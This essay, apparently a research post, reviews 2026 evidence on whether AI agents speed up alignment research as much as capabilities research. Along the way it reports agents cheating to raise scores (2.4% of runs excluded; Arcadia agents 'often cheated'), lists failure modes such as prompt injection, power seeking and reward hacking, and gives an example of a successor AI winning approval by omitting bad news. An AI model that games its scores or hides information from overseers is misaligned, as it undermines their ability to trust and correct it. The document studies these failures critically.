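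The commenter still preferred secrecy, because the invention seemed too central to AI capability, and suggested that its inventors could demonstrate it to the labs later, when little time was left. Demski thought outsiders would find it even harder to influence the labs by then, because training would be more expensive. He admitted that the stories assume an unrealistically good invention. They also assume that its benefits outweigh the lost time, which the commenter doubted.

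Demski's argument also assumes that labs care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed. He conceded to his main critic that if they don't, sharing almost any insight that improves capabilities is a bad idea. The critic expected people to build superintelligence whether the AI gave them a false solution or said "I don't know". Demski also has to assume that scheming isn't the more immediate danger. *Taking LLMs Seriously* acknowledges that giving a model better knowledge of itself could make it more aware of its situation.

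The critic has to assume that slop and weakness are nearly the same thing. This is doubtful for confabulation, since tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in late 2026 found that leading models differ widely in how often they guess at facts they don't know. Developers can probably reduce guessing without making a model much more powerful, and this part of Demski's programme has the best chance of favouring safety. It remains plausible, though, that improving a model's ability to understand new subjects correctly would make it more powerful to the same degree.

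### When the tools become easy to build

In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI to do more and more of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly. It would still be hard to get people to trust the right ones, and to make sure they are accurate on questions whose answers are hard to check.

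Forecasting is one of the easier cases, because people eventually find out whether a forecast was right. Forethought worries most about conceptual research. People are poor judges of whether an explanation clarifies a problem or merely satisfies them, so training on what they find helpful could easily produce persuasive errors. Human feedback would also become relatively expensive as AI took over the rest of the work. AI judges would be cheaper, but their subtle errors might compound.

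This partly supports Demski's critic, since many of the improvements would happen without safety researchers' help. But the remaining problem is very close to the one Demski described. Forethought recommended starting now on work that takes human time, such as recording researchers' discussions to use as training data, and on studying how tools could mislead people without anyone noticing.

Forethought warned that a mediocre early tool could become hard to displace, because people adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption itself builds trust. This gives Demski another reason to publish good methods early. However, Forethought had no clear picture of how to keep a tool accurate where its users can't check it.

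## What AI contributes to alignment research in 2026

Demski based his claim that models help capabilities research more than safety research on his own experience in 2024. There is better evidence now, because AI agents have begun to do alignment research themselves. They do it well when a program can score the result but poorly when someone first has to work out what to measure, and working that out is a large part of safety research.

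### Problems that a program can score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) opens with a question close to Demski's: since AI models already help build their successors, can they help alignment researchers in the same way?

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

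Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 somewhat overstates their performance. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. The team suspected it had applied the method badly.

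*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten faults that a deployed model could plausibly have.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
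| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it has the information to know is false |
| Confabulation | Makes claims that the source in front of it doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
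| Reward hacking | Satisfies a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealed uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the agents worked on one small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then searched for a remedy in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading each other's results. In each round, an agent chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that copied a stronger model's answers or used benchmark data. Training with each approved method then ran for about 30 minutes on a single processor.

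Chen and colleagues scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed on each. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%, but one that closes 80%, 40% and 0% scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 40%. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

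For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every test. But the improvements were partial: on sycophancy, the full system covered 23% of the distance in one comparison and 29% in another.

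Two of the ten failures, confabulation and concealed uncertainty, are among the faults Demski most wanted to fix. The agents reduced both with brief training and little loss of general ability, so developers can probably make a model more honest about its limits without first making it much more powerful. But the evidence comes from small models, and misreporting a source is a different mistake from inventing a paper from memory.

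### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had two and a half years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees.

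The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which probably scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Researchers might have fixed that if they could have run even a few experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore took the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining them.

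They then tested whether the agents would do better if they started from human ideas. In 30 runs, the agent began with one researcher's idea, which it had to implement faithfully before it could change or abandon it. In another 30, the agent chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because every run began with a survey of methods that human researchers had published. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing that survey cut the distance covered from 29% to 21%.

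Wen and colleagues had found that their nine agents improved faster and got further when each began with a different broad direction, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance made the results much worse, perhaps because they commit agents too early, whereas a broad direction only keeps them from all trying the same things. But Chen and colleagues also gave each of five agents a different human idea, and that didn't help either.

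Cheating was too rare to affect the main results. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating, and none of the methods they reported came from those runs. They warned that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

In an early study closer to what a lab would do, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet could only write training data, and it had to improve all ten behaviours without making any of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, and the unfinished model had already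 received some alignment training.

These experiments show that AI can do useful alignment research, which is more than Demski could get from it in 2024. But they don't show that AI helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. An agent that can raise a score for honesty by trial and error can presumably raise a score for coding the same way. Chen and colleagues worried that progress on alignment might be slower. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

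### When nobody can score the work

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a general reason to expect such a difference. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and adjust the training, but alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Experts can disagree about that judgement or all make the same mistake.

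Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a lab starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, and its agents produce ten studies that each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, they may provide only as much evidence as a single study, which leaves the chance at 33%. A lab that treated them as independent would then be badly overconfident, even though every study could be correct within its stated limits.

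Human researchers also make errors that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, which is close to Demski's complaint about convincing answers. Agents trained the same way may also make the same mistakes, and reviewers will have more work to read in less time. In other sciences, later experiments often expose bad judgement, but in alignment a mistake might come to light only after a lab has released a dangerous model. Nobody has yet measured whether agents make more undetected errors than people do.

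Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes how a safety team outside the big labs tried to use such agents in its daily work. The team built a scaffold, software that gives agents a task, scores their results and restarts them when they go wrong. The scaffold worked well on narrow tasks with clear measures of success, but few of the team's researchers used it, and it didn't speed up their work. The researchers spent most of their time thinking about threats, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and by the time a project had a clear measure of success, most of the work was done.

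The agents were extremely good at running well-specified experiments but very poor at interpreting them or choosing the next question. They often cheated when the team told them to improve a score. Telling them to do good science instead reduced the cheating, but they then spent far too much effort checking uninteresting details. Each correction made the instructions longer and the scaffold harder to use.

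However, the agents didn't always need a good measure. In the run the team considered by far its most successful, the agents reached the top score almost immediately and then devised harder tests of their own. They did much the same when the team repeated the run.

Arcadia Impact based its finding of no speedup on its researchers' experience and didn't time them with and without the scaffold. A lab with better software might get more from the same models, and the team admitted it knew little about how labs work. Bowkis also collaborated on the project, so the argument and the researchers' experience aren't entirely independent. Still, Arcadia's account is compatible with the success of Chen and colleagues, whose agents started with the benchmarks already chosen.

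### Mathematics and what a proof checker can fix

Models have improved most in mathematics since Demski complained about their proofs. In February 2025 he asked whether anyone could name an LLM's contribution to science or mathematics that wasn't already available elsewhere. He was responding to the researcher Cole Wyeth, who had written that LLMs had never done anything important and had proved no theorem that anyone cared about.

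Demski thought Wyeth was probably too pessimistic. He had heard of a chemist who fixed a failed synthesis with an LLM's suggestion and then couldn't find the idea anywhere online. He also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model identified the city as Paris. So a model can combine scattered facts to reach a conclusion that isn't in any one of them. But people already knew where Paris was, and Demski wanted an example of new knowledge.

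The replies offered some borderline cases. FunSearch, a DeepMind system, had used an LLM to write millions of programs, a few of which solved a problem about arrangements of points that already interested mathematicians. A sceptic replied that the LLM was only one part of a larger search. In another case, LLMs suggested a conjecture, and after the human researchers had proved it, LLMs found a more elegant proof. But the researchers had to pick that proof out of many bad ones. One reply, apparently from Wyeth, said that proving any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed it for the purpose.

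By late 2026, leading models could prove very hard theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so Wyeth's doubts about theorems are now out of date.

Lean would reject the circular proofs that Demski used to get. A model can still add the missing claim to the theorem's assumptions, but a reader can find it there without searching the whole proof. The reader only has to trust the checker and read the statement and its definitions, and mathematicians usually agree on what those mean for a well-known conjecture.

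Agent foundations rarely has that advantage. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that an agent can trust its successor. A model defines a trustworthy successor as one that takes only actions the original agent would approve of after hearing the successor's explanation. The model then describes a successor, and Lean confirms that this successor fits the definition. But a successor that wins approval by leaving bad news out of its explanation would also fit, so the proof is valid but doesn't show that the agent can trust its successor. Checking the proof in Lean could make the mistake more convincing, since readers may assume that the check covers the definition too.

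### New theory and open-ended research

In 2026, researchers in agent foundations were much less impressed by language models than mathematicians had reason to be. In an online discussion that year, one described a colleague who tried to give an LLM a task about once a day. The models were most useful as a better search engine, finding known facts relevant to the problem. They could often write useful code, and occasionally they combined known facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything new, they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

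This closely resembles Demski's experience in 2024, including the gap he described. The researcher said that Claude had recently begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically, even before the release of Claude Fable. The researcher saw no significant improvement in theory from Fable or OpenAI's Sol, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. The colleague was still testing both and had seen improvements mainly in things that earlier models already did fairly well. Two people's impressions can't settle whether newer models are better at theory, especially when models change every few months, but neither person had found that better coding and better proofs clearly brought better theory.

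AI also shows poor judgement outside safety research. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news article, reports on an experiment by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two new machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The original researchers graded the system's papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

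The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own confabulations. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too generously. It also kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. Two papers are a small sample, and another expert thought tighter controls on the system would solve some of the problems. Still, the pattern is very close to Arcadia's. It suggests that models struggle with open-ended judgement in any field, so capabilities research benefits more from AI than alignment research does to the extent that it requires less of that judgement.

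### The missing comparison

None of this evidence measures the ratio that Demski cares about. Chen and colleagues measured progress on alignment but not on capabilities, and Arcadia offered its scaffold only to its own safety researchers. Arcadia Impact asked frontier labs to report, separately for capabilities and safety research, which parts AI does, how much faster the researchers work, what still holds them back and how the labs monitor the agents. If the labs have to keep some of this private, Arcadia wants outsiders to estimate it as best they can, drawing on external safety organisations.
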